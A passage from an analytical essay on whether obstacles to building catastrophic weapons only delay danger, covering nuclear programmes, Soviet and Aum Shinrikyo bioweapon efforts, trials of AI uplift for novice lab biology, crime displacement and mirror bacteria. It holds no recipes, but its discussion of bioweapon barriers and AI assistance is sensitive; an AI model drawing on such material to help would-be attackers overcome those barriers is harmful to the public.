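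Iran is harder to classify. When Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, forty years after Hymans's starting date, it had no known nuclear weapon. But it had enriched uranium to close to weapons grade, so lack of technical skill no longer explained most of the delay. Hymans had warned years earlier that bombing Iran might speed up its work, because its best scientists seemed reluctant to build a bomb for their government and an attack could change their minds. If he was right, force can destroy a project's equipment while making its builders more persistent.

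### Can people lose the skill?

Baldwin said that mankind had never undone an invention. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this might be wrong even for nuclear weapons, because designing them depends on tacit knowledge, a skill that people learn by practice and from one another and that written instructions do not convey.

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers. The designers had computer models of how a bomb would behave, but they needed judgement to tell when a model left out something important. They acquired that judgement by working beside experienced colleagues and by comparing their predictions with the results of nuclear tests. If tests stopped and the experienced designers retired, the next generation would inherit the documents but not all of the skill, and would have to reinvent the rest.

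The early history of the bomb gives this argument some support. On Hymans's dates, the United States took three years to build one, the Soviet Union four and Britain six. Yet Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had helped to build it. If the right information were enough, both countries should have been much faster than the United States.

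MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". Hymans likes this as a way to disarm without a grand treaty. If governments came to see the bomb as old-fashioned and useless, they would cut the laboratories' budgets and the practical knowledge would gradually disappear. Meanwhile, the possibility that some old bombs still worked would deter attacks. He thinks the bomb is spreading slowly enough for the world to wait.

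The United States lost one such skill for a time. It made Fogbank, a secret material for some of its warheads, until 1989 and later dismantled the plant. When it needed more Fogbank in the 2000s, few records and few experienced workers remained, and engineers spent years relearning how to make it.

They did learn, however, which suggests that lost skills slow later builders more than they stop them. People who try again know that a bomb is possible, and they have better computers and decades of published physics. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using public information. In about three years they produced a design that experts considered credible. They never had to build it, so the experiment did not test manufacturing skills. But a crude bomb takes less skill to build than a compact modern warhead,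 and it can still destroy a city.

Neglect would therefore probably delay a return to nuclear weapons without ruling it out. The delay could still be valuable, since a country that needed five years to rearm would give others time to notice. There is little sign of neglect now, because the nuclear powers are renewing their arsenals and training new designers to do it.

### The Soviet biological programme and Aum Shinrikyo

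A biological weapons programme does not need uranium or an enormous enrichment plant, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that it needs no less organisation than a nuclear one. Living organisms are much less predictable than machine parts, and she argued that success depends on teams who have worked together for a long time and can share what they learn.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest in history. From the 1970s it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. Drawing on interviews with former members, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the programme achieved little for its size. She found that secrecy kept teams from learning from one another and that officials interfered in scientific decisions. Moving production of an existing weapon to a new site took years, even though the site received the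 documents and some of the experienced staff.

Difficulty slowed the most ambitious work in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the country still obtained very dangerous weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and former officials later said the programme could have produced anthrax by the ton. The programme shrank when the Soviet Union, which funded it, collapsed.

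Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war and wanted to hasten it, had far fewer people and only a few years. But it had a lot of money, members with scientific degrees, and leaders who were willing to kill on a huge scale. In the early 1990s it repeatedly released what it believed to be botulinum toxin and anthrax. Nobody is known to have died from these attacks, and its anthrax was a harmless strain.

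In a 2011 study that drew on interviews with imprisoned members of the cult, Richard Danzig and colleagues found that its scientists lacked practical experience with the organisms. They also found that a small circle of loyal followers did most of the work in secret, which limited the expertise available. Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion. Hymans found roughly the same weaknesses in badly run nuclear projects.

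The cult did more harm with chemicals. In its best-known attack, it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The police raided its premises two days later, so nobody can say whether it would have solved its problems with biological weapons given a few more years. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from groups like this to Russian roulette, because many will prove harmless but some will not.

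Difficulty provides much less protection against people who already have the training. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory. Some outside experts doubt that the evidence proves this, but if the FBI was right, he already had the years of training that Aum lacked.

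### Is the skill becoming easier to acquire?

Artificial intelligence might reduce the difficulty for everyone else by giving beginners expert advice on demand. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a study in which AI made 57 novices about four times as accurate on biological tasks done entirely on a computer. Beginners who can answer such questions may still be unable to do the laboratory work.

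*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

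AI did not help on the main test, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce.

However, the test was weak because only nine people succeeded in total. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36 per cent of the time. The planners had expected far more people to finish. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had too, forecasting success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. The work was harder than they expected both with and without AI, as Armstrong's generalised friction argument would suggest.

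Hong and colleagues found some signs that AI helped when they examined partial progress. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing and maintaining cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The results are therefore compatible with no benefit and with a fairly large one.

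Two details seem to support the view that tacit knowledge was the problem. Both groups named YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. During the study, participants with AI also became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a different explanation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which people had to choose the right materials on a computer before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones. Only 29 went on to use materials and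 a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41 per cent) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, and report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the worst mistakes.

The 41 per cent figure probably overstates everyone's manual ability, since the people who chose well may also have been more capable. It also covers only one task. But the reanalysis weakens the case for tacit knowledge as a lasting barrier, because some of the failures that looked like clumsiness came from bad advice, which AI companies can correct much faster than beginners can gain years of experience.

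About a week earlier, Mak and other SecureBio scientists had made a broader argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026). They complain that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills of very different difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, they estimate, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a poor safeguard.

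The trial supports them in part. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the planners had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit knowledge. Yet 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. Learning each basic skill in a few weeks is evidently easier than getting a long series of them to work.

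There does not seem to be a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models yet. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices only wrote plans, and says the company's laboratory trials are at an early stage. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists two laboratory pilots from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence that AI helped, and the other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI. Professional researchers seem to face a similar limit. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

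If later models do help more, the danger may not rise in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The estimated risk rises less than the novices' success, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the things that a would-be attacker lacks.

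The trial is also a poor guide to what a group could do, because its participants worked alone. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), physical work still limits lone attackers who have good information, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment. Aum shows that organisation is not enough if members cannot criticise each other's work. Accurate advice from outside might partly make up for the lack of internal criticism, if the leader listened to it.

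### Stopping a builder and stopping the danger

An obstacle can stop every builder who meets it today and still only delay the catastrophe. Suppose that a group like Aum can expect five years before the police break it up, and that the weapon it wants takes eight years to develop. The group fails. If the time needed falls by 10 per cent a year, a similar group that starts five years later will need only

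$$8 \times 0.9^5 \approx 4.7$$

years, and will finish just before the police arrive. The difficulty stopped the first group completely, but it delayed the danger by a few years. If the time needed had stayed at eight years, the second group would have failed as well, and so would every similar group after it.

The nuclear record since 1970 is closer to the case in which the time needed stays the same. The technology became easier to obtain, but the management of large projects did not improve, and most later builders ran out of time or patience. Biological weapons may be moving towards the other case, because a small group needs less management and AI could supply some of the expertise it lacks. The 2025 trial suggests that this shift had not gone very far by then, but the reanalysis gives a reason to expect it to continue.

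The number of builders matters too. Five people in the trial completed the core sequence without help from AI, so a success rate of 6.6 per cent is much less reassuring if hundreds of people try than if one does. How much each later builder adds to the danger also matters. When Libya failed, the world had one fewer nuclear power than it might have had, but the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads, and the risk of a war between them was much the same. A biological weapon that could start a pandemic would be different, because a single group with no rival and no arsenal might be able to cause a catastrophe.

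## If one route is blocked, is another taken?

When a weapons programme fails, the danger may remain if somebody can get the same result in another way. The reply's second premise is that if an obstacle permanently blocks one route, another replaces it. People support this with two easily confused ideas: that several routes exist side by side, so closing one leaves the others open, and that people who meet an obstacle move their effort to a different route. Either can be true without the other. Several groups might work on unrelated weapons and never consider switching, while a single group might have only one plan and think of a second only after the first is blocked.

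### Several routes at once

Suppose that a catastrophe could come about by five routes, that each has a 30 per cent chance of ever succeeding, and that these chances are independent. The eventual probability is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If an obstacle closes one route completely, four remain, and the figure falls to

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.76.$$

If a weaker obstacle instead halves the chance of success on every route, it falls to

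$$1 - 0.85^5 \approx 0.56.$$

Closing one route lowers the eventual probability of catastrophe by only seven percentage points because the routes overlap. In 76 per cent of the cases where the closed route would have succeeded, at least one of the others succeeds too. Each further closure lowers the probability by more than the one before, so the small effect of the first understates what the whole effort can achieve. The probability is 66 per cent with two routes closed, 51 per cent with three, 30 per cent with four and zero with all five.

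An obstacle that every route shares can do more than these figures suggest. Suppose that all five routes need the same rare material, and that there is an even chance that no builder ever gets it. Each route then has a 15 per cent chance of success, exactly as in the halving example, but the eventual probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.83 \approx 0.42,$$

instead of 56 per cent. The routes now fail together, and having five ways to use a material is no help to somebody who cannot get any. The disadvantage is that they also open together. If the material becomes easy to buy, the figure goes straight back to 83 per cent.

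The routes to a nuclear weapon share an obstacle of this kind. A builder can enrich uranium, which means separating out its rare explosive form, or can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium. Export controls on enrichment equipment hinder only the first method, and a ban on extraction plants hinders only the second. But every nuclear weapon so far has needed at least one of these materials. Both are scarce and hard to make, and international inspectors keep accounts of them.

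The physicist Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, identifies fissile material as the bottleneck to building a homemade nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said in print that a crude bomb could be very simple, and his comments prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs of their own. Knowledge of the design spread without producing any homemade bombs. But Nielsen describes the material as only "somewhat well controlled", and in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) he considers it fortunate that nobody knows an easy way to make it.

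All these figures assume that people whose route closes simply stop. Suppose instead that they join the builders on the other four routes, and that their help raises each chance of success from 30 to 36 per cent. The eventual probability is then

$$1 - 0.64^4 \approx 0.83,$$

and the obstacle has achieved nothing. If only half of them switch, and each chance rises to 33 per cent, the figure is 80 per cent. So it matters a good deal how many people switch.

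### Hijackers and metal detectors

The best-known evidence on switching concerns aircraft hijackers. In January 1973, American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors. Landes found in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that the number of American hijackings then fell substantially, and that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976. Judged by hijackings alone, the policy worked.

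In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler tested whether six government policies changed the numbers of different kinds of terrorist attack. They used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, which involves people or institutions from more than one country. Their statistical model allowed the number of each kind of attack to depend on the recent numbers of every other kind. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run.

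The replacement could be more harmful than the original. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, note that terrorists mainly switched to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings in the 1970s. Hijackings also rose again between 1978 and 1981 as hijackers found ways around the metal detectors. Some smuggled plastic guns aboard, and others threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they said were flammable.

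Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) systematically reviewed five studies, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports their figures. Tighter airport security was followed by about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined change was not statistically significant. Other attacks seem to have almost completely replaced the hijackings. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found a one-to-one switch to kidnappings and other complex operations.

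There are reasons to be less sure. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. A statistically insignificant result is also compatible with a moderate fall or rise in the total. Other changes came at about the same time as metal detectors. Courts had begun to give hijackers very long sentences (almost thirty years on average between 1972 and 1974, by Landes's count), and in February 1973 Cuba agreed to punish hijackers or send them back. Kidnapping might well have become more common in the 1970s even without metal detectors. A Public Safety Canada summary of the field found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism policy.

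Whether hijackers turn to other kinds of attack also depends on what they want. A group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get them by seizing an embassy instead of an aeroplane. But many people who hijacked American airliners wanted to go to Cuba, and for them kidnapping an ambassador was no substitute.

Total numbers of attacks cannot show whether the same people switched to other kinds of attack. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to testing this by following only the groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Some other kinds of attack by these groups increased, which criminologists call displacement. Others decreased even though the detectors did nothing to prevent them, an effect known as diffusion of benefits.

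### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

Criminologists have studied displacement in ordinary crime much more often. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crimes harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks and lighting. Across 574 checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26 per cent and diffusion of benefits, meaning a fall in crime beyond the measure's targets, in 27 per cent. In the 13 evaluations where the amounts could be compared, any crime that moved to other places was usually less than the crime prevented.

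The percentages should be treated as a general guide, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*. They are based on two reviewers' records of whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement. Some displacement is also hard to detect. For example, a burglar who switches to internet fraud disappears from the burglary figures and may never appear in any others.

A newer review, CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, covers studies published up to March 2021 and reports signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55 per cent. This is higher than Guerette and Bowers found, partly because the two reviews counted differently. Guerette and Bowers counted individual checks, and the evaluations they reviewed made between five and six each on average. A study could easily find displacement in only one of its checks,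 and CREST counted such a study as a positive result. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it.

Most of this evidence is about crime moving to another place. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies, 27 of them randomised, which contained 78 tests of concentrating police on small, high-crime areas. It concluded that the benefits were more likely to spread to neighbouring streets than the crime was to move there. This is good evidence about street crime, but switching weapons is different from moving to another street. CREST found only one study that showed offenders changing targets and only a few that showed them changing methods, and it names terrorism as a subject where this lack of evidence matters.

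One of its examples is closer to what people fear from technology. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees began helping cocaine traffickers by providing access cards or information. The smugglers had recruited people whom the new security was designed to let through, rather than switching to another port or another drug.

### From burglars to states and laboratories

The percentages for crime cannot simply be applied to weapons programmes, but the reasons behind them may still be useful. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives three: how motivated the offender is, how well he knows the alternatives, and whether suitable opportunities are available. Career criminals are more likely to switch than casual ones. A casual shoplifter whose local supermarket improves its security will probably not travel to a distant one to steal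 the odd item.

A government that wants nuclear weapons is much more like the career criminal. It has money and specialists, and it can keep trying for decades, whereas most evaluations of crime prevention last a few years at most. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that might one day have produced plutonium, Iraq's weapons project relied mainly on enriching uranium. North Korea agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium production, then secretly acquired enrichment equipment.

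But a second route may be much slower than the first, even if it is open. Neither Iraq nor North Korea got its first bomb by switching routes. Iraq never got one, and North Korea returned to plutonium when the agreement collapsed. Its first test is generally thought to have used plutonium.

Under American pressure, France cancelled the sale of a plant for extracting plutonium to South Korea in 1976, and South Korea ended its weapons project soon afterwards instead of turning to uranium. The cancelled sale hindered only the plutonium route, but the threat to American protection made the bomb less attractive however South Korea might build it.

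For a laboratory, familiarity is probably more important. Scientists who have spent years learning one technique cannot switch to an unrelated one in a month, for the same reasons that made biological weapons difficult for Aum Shinrikyo. They can more easily switch to a related technique that uses the same skills and equipment. An obstacle is therefore most likely to stop a laboratory when it blocks a whole family of related methods.

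Builders who intend no harm may switch to something harmless if their route is blocked. A company forbidden to sell a dangerous product may make as much money from a safe one, whereas people who want to kill on a large scale need another way to do that. But a replacement is not safe if what makes it useful also makes it dangerous. Nielsen argues that a deep enough understanding of biology serves both medicine and weapons, so a company that reached that understanding another way could recreate the danger without meaning to.

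Finally, a replacement may be less harmful than what it replaces. Aum's sarin attack was terrible, but the biological weapons that the cult failed to make might have killed thousands. A table of terrorist incidents would not show this difference, because either attack would count as one incident.

### Will people obtain every important capability?

A route can also reopen long after everyone has given up on it, because later builders have better tools. Bostrom (2009) extends this idea in *The Future of Humanity*. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide.

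Research funding affects which capabilities come first, but Bostrom expects the neglected ones to come eventually. He compares this to a journey: it may be hard to tell where a traveller will be after one hour but easy to tell that she will have arrived after five. Somebody may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort. For example, hobbyists can now buy computers more powerful than any government owned in 1960, although the engineers who made this possible were mostly working for other customers.

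The EA Forum topic page *Technological completion conjecture* describes the conjecture as covering all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, but Bostrom limits it to important basic ones. He also offers a weaker version, that people will obtain most of these, and says that somebody might find the general idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. He says the conjecture could be false because a capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with unlimited time, or because people might be able to develop a capability and never do so.

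Bostrom's argument assumes that development continues. A nuclear war or a collapse of civilisation could end research for good, so one catastrophe would prevent all the later ones. Research can also stop in one field while continuing in others, and Bostrom's argument is stronger when the field is neglected than when it is banned. If nobody is interested in a weapon, cheaper tools make it more likely that someone will eventually build it on a whim. If governments ban the work and watch for it, a tiny effort can succeed only if they fail to notice it. Cheaper tools make such efforts harder to notice, so a ban may have to become stricter over time to remain equally effective.

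The conjecture also has no deadline, so no amount of waiting for a missing technology would refute it. Bostrom has to assume that the yearly chances discussed earlier add up to infinity for every important capability. General progress is a reason to expect these chances to rise, but a durable ban could shrink them quickly enough to keep the sum finite.

The conjecture is about capabilities, and Bostrom writes that obtaining a capability does not imply that anybody will use it, as with nuclear missiles so far. So even if the conjecture is true, it supports the second premise only as a claim about what people will be able to do, not about what they will do.

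### Nielsen's objection

In February 2026 Nielsen argued that people's decisions influence which technologies they discover. He allowed that simple technologies, which he describes as low in the technology tree, might be discovered whatever people decide. Higher up, the number of possible designs grows exponentially, and he concluded that "almost all possible technologies will never be invented", however long and hard people search. The ideas and institutions that guide the search therefore affect which technologies people find and how dangerous the world becomes.

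The claim about numbers is hard to dispute. A machine that depends on 100 yes-or-no design choices has

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

possible versions. Testing a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years, or roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Real machines involve far more than 100 choices.

But this does not by itself refute Bostrom, because he was writing about capabilities, and many designs can provide the same capability. People can cycle even though nobody will ever build most of the possible bicycles. If one design in a million provides some dangerous capability, a search that tries three million designs at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, even though it examines almost none of the $10^{30}$ possibilities. If only one design in $10^{25}$ works, the same search will almost certainly fail. Nielsen and Bostrom therefore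 disagree mainly about capabilities that only a tiny fraction of designs provide.

People don't search at random, either. Nielsen himself argued in his 2023 notes that dangerous new weapons usually come from improved understanding, which directs the search to the right place. Nobody would have found the atomic bomb by trying arrangements of metal, but physicists who understood fission needed to consider only a few materials. Understanding can make a capability reachable even if very few designs provide it. Nielsen could answer that institutions also influence what people try to understand. That seems right, but it is hard to steer basic research away from a weapon nobody has yet imagined.

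Nielsen's argument is least comforting about simple dangers. He worries most about "recipes for ruin", cheap and easy technologies that could end humanity. If any exist, they are presumably low in the tree, where he concedes that discovery may be close to inevitable. He thinks artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would very likely find some. Institutions have much more opportunity to affect the outcome when a weapon is complicated and only a few large projects could build it. The cobalt bomb, a thermonuclear weapon meant to spread lasting radioactive contamination, may be an example. Leo Szilard proposed it in 1950, and several governments could presumably have built one since, but as far as Nielsen knows nobody has.

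Institutions would still matter if Bostrom were entirely right, because his conjecture applies to protective capabilities too. If a vaccine against some engineered virus is possible and important, people would eventually have both the vaccine and the virus. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom argues that the order in which technologies arrive can make an important difference even if every possible technology is certain to come. A vaccine could prevent the pandemic if it were ready ten years before the virus, but could protect only the survivors if it came ten years after.

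## What could end the danger first: defence, restraint and preparation

LessWrong's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* quotes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who told the House of Lords in 1945 that "it is not enough to make war rare". Rarer wars would lower the hazard rate, but Russell wanted to end the danger. He expected atomic bombs to fall eventually unless the world abolished serious war. He therefore accepted the reply's third premise, that nothing ends the danger first, as a description of what would happen if people carried on as before.

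### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), extends Russell's worry to technologies that nobody has invented yet. He first imagines that atomic bombs had turned out to be easy to make. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's story, Szilard also realises that anybody could set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He cannot explain the danger to other physicists without spreading the idea. If the government bans nuclear physics, the physicists it shuts out will wonder why, and some will work out the answer. Nobody can confiscate all the world's glass and metal. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed.

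His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, which is roughly today's, governments cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no institution can reliably solve global problems when countries' vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

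Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, the third premise holds by default, but the danger could still end. He considers four ways to end it: stopping technological development, changing people's motives, policing that prevents nearly every serious crime, and effective global governance.

He expects little from the first two. A complete halt would require an end to invention everywhere, and he would count permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. The trouble with changing motives is that a few dangerous people may be enough. Suppose that a million people are willing to cause mass destruction, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is somewhere between one and a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Persuading half of them to give up the idea prevents devastation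 only if the number needed is above 500,000. The chance of that is

$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{6} \approx 0.05.$$

If the range covered three factors of ten instead of six, the chance would be 10 per cent. Bostrom likewise suggests that halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

That leaves policing and governance. For a weapon as easy to make as his imaginary bomb, Bostrom thinks governments would need to watch everyone in the world all the time, perhaps starting before anyone had invented it. He acknowledges very serious drawbacks but says almost nothing about them, because he thinks they are well known. One is that a tyrant could use a system able to stop every murderer to stop every opponent as well. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too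 heavily on governance.

Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make their extinction nearly inevitable, even if today's institutions never improve. He also points out that which of the two is closer to the truth depends on more than the laws of physics. For instance, whether a new virus can cause a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems respond to it. People can change some of these circumstances, making the world less vulnerable without policing everyone.

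### Does the defence arrive in the time gained?

Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that, for instance, a vaccine is ready before the virus it protects against.

Sandberg gives encryption as a clear example in *Differential Technology Development*. A large enough quantum computer would use quantum physics to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines, and could break most of the encryption that now protects messages and payments. Nobody has built one that large, but cryptographers have already designed replacements they expect to withstand such a machine, and governments and companies are starting to install them.

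Suppose that installing the replacements takes eight years and that messages must stay secret for ten years after somebody sends them. Eavesdroppers can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until they have a machine that can read them, so everyone needs

$$8 + 10 = 18$$

years before the machine arrives. If it arrives after fifteen, eavesdroppers can read the last three years of messages sent under the old system while those messages still matter. If technical trouble delays the machine by another five years, they get nothing of value. The machine still comes, but the delay has prevented the harm altogether. This works only if people keep to their timetable. If they hear about the trouble and begin the replacement five years later, the same messages are exposed as before.

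Protective technologies can also be safer substitutes for dangerous ones. Sandberg gives the example of solar panels, which have become about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about a tenth as much. Governments and companies that bought panels while they were expensive therefore helped solar power become competitive with fossil fuels sooner.

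A danger that nobody recognises is harder to prepare for. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber, so Soviet research helped to weaken radar, which had once been an important defence against bombers.

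Protection may also come late for lack of funding. Nielsen notes that safety is often a public good, so people can benefit without contributing and the market provides too little of it. He suggests taxing dangerous technologies for the harm they do. Sandberg points out, however, that a protective project can go ahead if just one funder sees its value, even if all the others mistakenly refuse. But money and foresight don't guarantee that a defence is possible. Bostrom admits that differential development alone cannot help if destruction stays much easier than protection however far both advance, as seems to be the case with large nuclear missile attacks.

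### Technologies that people have refused

If no defence is possible, the remaining hope is that people refuse to build the dangerous technology. Sandberg reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies, including these five.

| Technology | Restriction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | American export controls in the 1990s | The code spread anyway |
| Embryonic stem cells | Limits on American federal funding from 1996 | Private and state money kept research going |
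| Weather as a weapon | Treaty of 1977 | Nobody has a militarily useful version |
| Blinding laser weapons | Protocol of 1995 | Interest seems low, though weapons that dazzle people exist |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in most countries | The bans seem to have worked |

These successes are weak evidence that people can give up a powerful technology. Sandberg thinks the cloning bans worked simply because very few people wanted to clone themselves, and attempts to control the weather during the Vietnam War had given unreliable results. Blinding lasers are a better example, because the Red Cross believed that production was about to begin, but armies have many other ways to disable an enemy.

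Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, or when many groups are involved. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. He predicts that somebody will eventually develop a cheap and deadly technology regardless of the law.

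But he also finds that stopping research is easier than stopping use. Criminals are already breaking the law, while most researchers work openly and need funding and a good reputation. Bans on recreational drugs have left them in wide use but drastically reduced scientific research on their effects. Research on psychedelic drugs is now recovering because attitudes have changed, so restraint delayed it by several decades but did not end it.

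### Mirror bacteria

One recent attempt at restraint concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules in living things could take either of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses mostly right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite form.

A mirror bacterium would find less food it could use. But immune systems, and the viruses that normally limit bacterial populations, recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that a mirror bacterium might therefore infect many kinds of plants and animals, as well as people, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Most existing antibiotics would probably have little or no effect on it.

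In December 2024 a group of scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science* and published a 299-page technical report. They thought creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had hoped to do it themselves, and according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists leading a major American grant for work on mirror cells. Slides from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, summarise the group's recommendations: nobody should create mirror bacteria, given what is known, but work on individual mirror molecules for medicine should continue. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some of the group stressed that science owes much to free inquiry, but still wanted to rule out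 this one line of work.

Official bodies have since responded mostly with advice. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for a global forum to agree on clear limits well before anybody can make a mirror organism. The Straits Times reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary global moratorium. The strongest decision it describes came in July 2026, when the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. The US rule does not cover most privately funded work, and no binding global ban exists.

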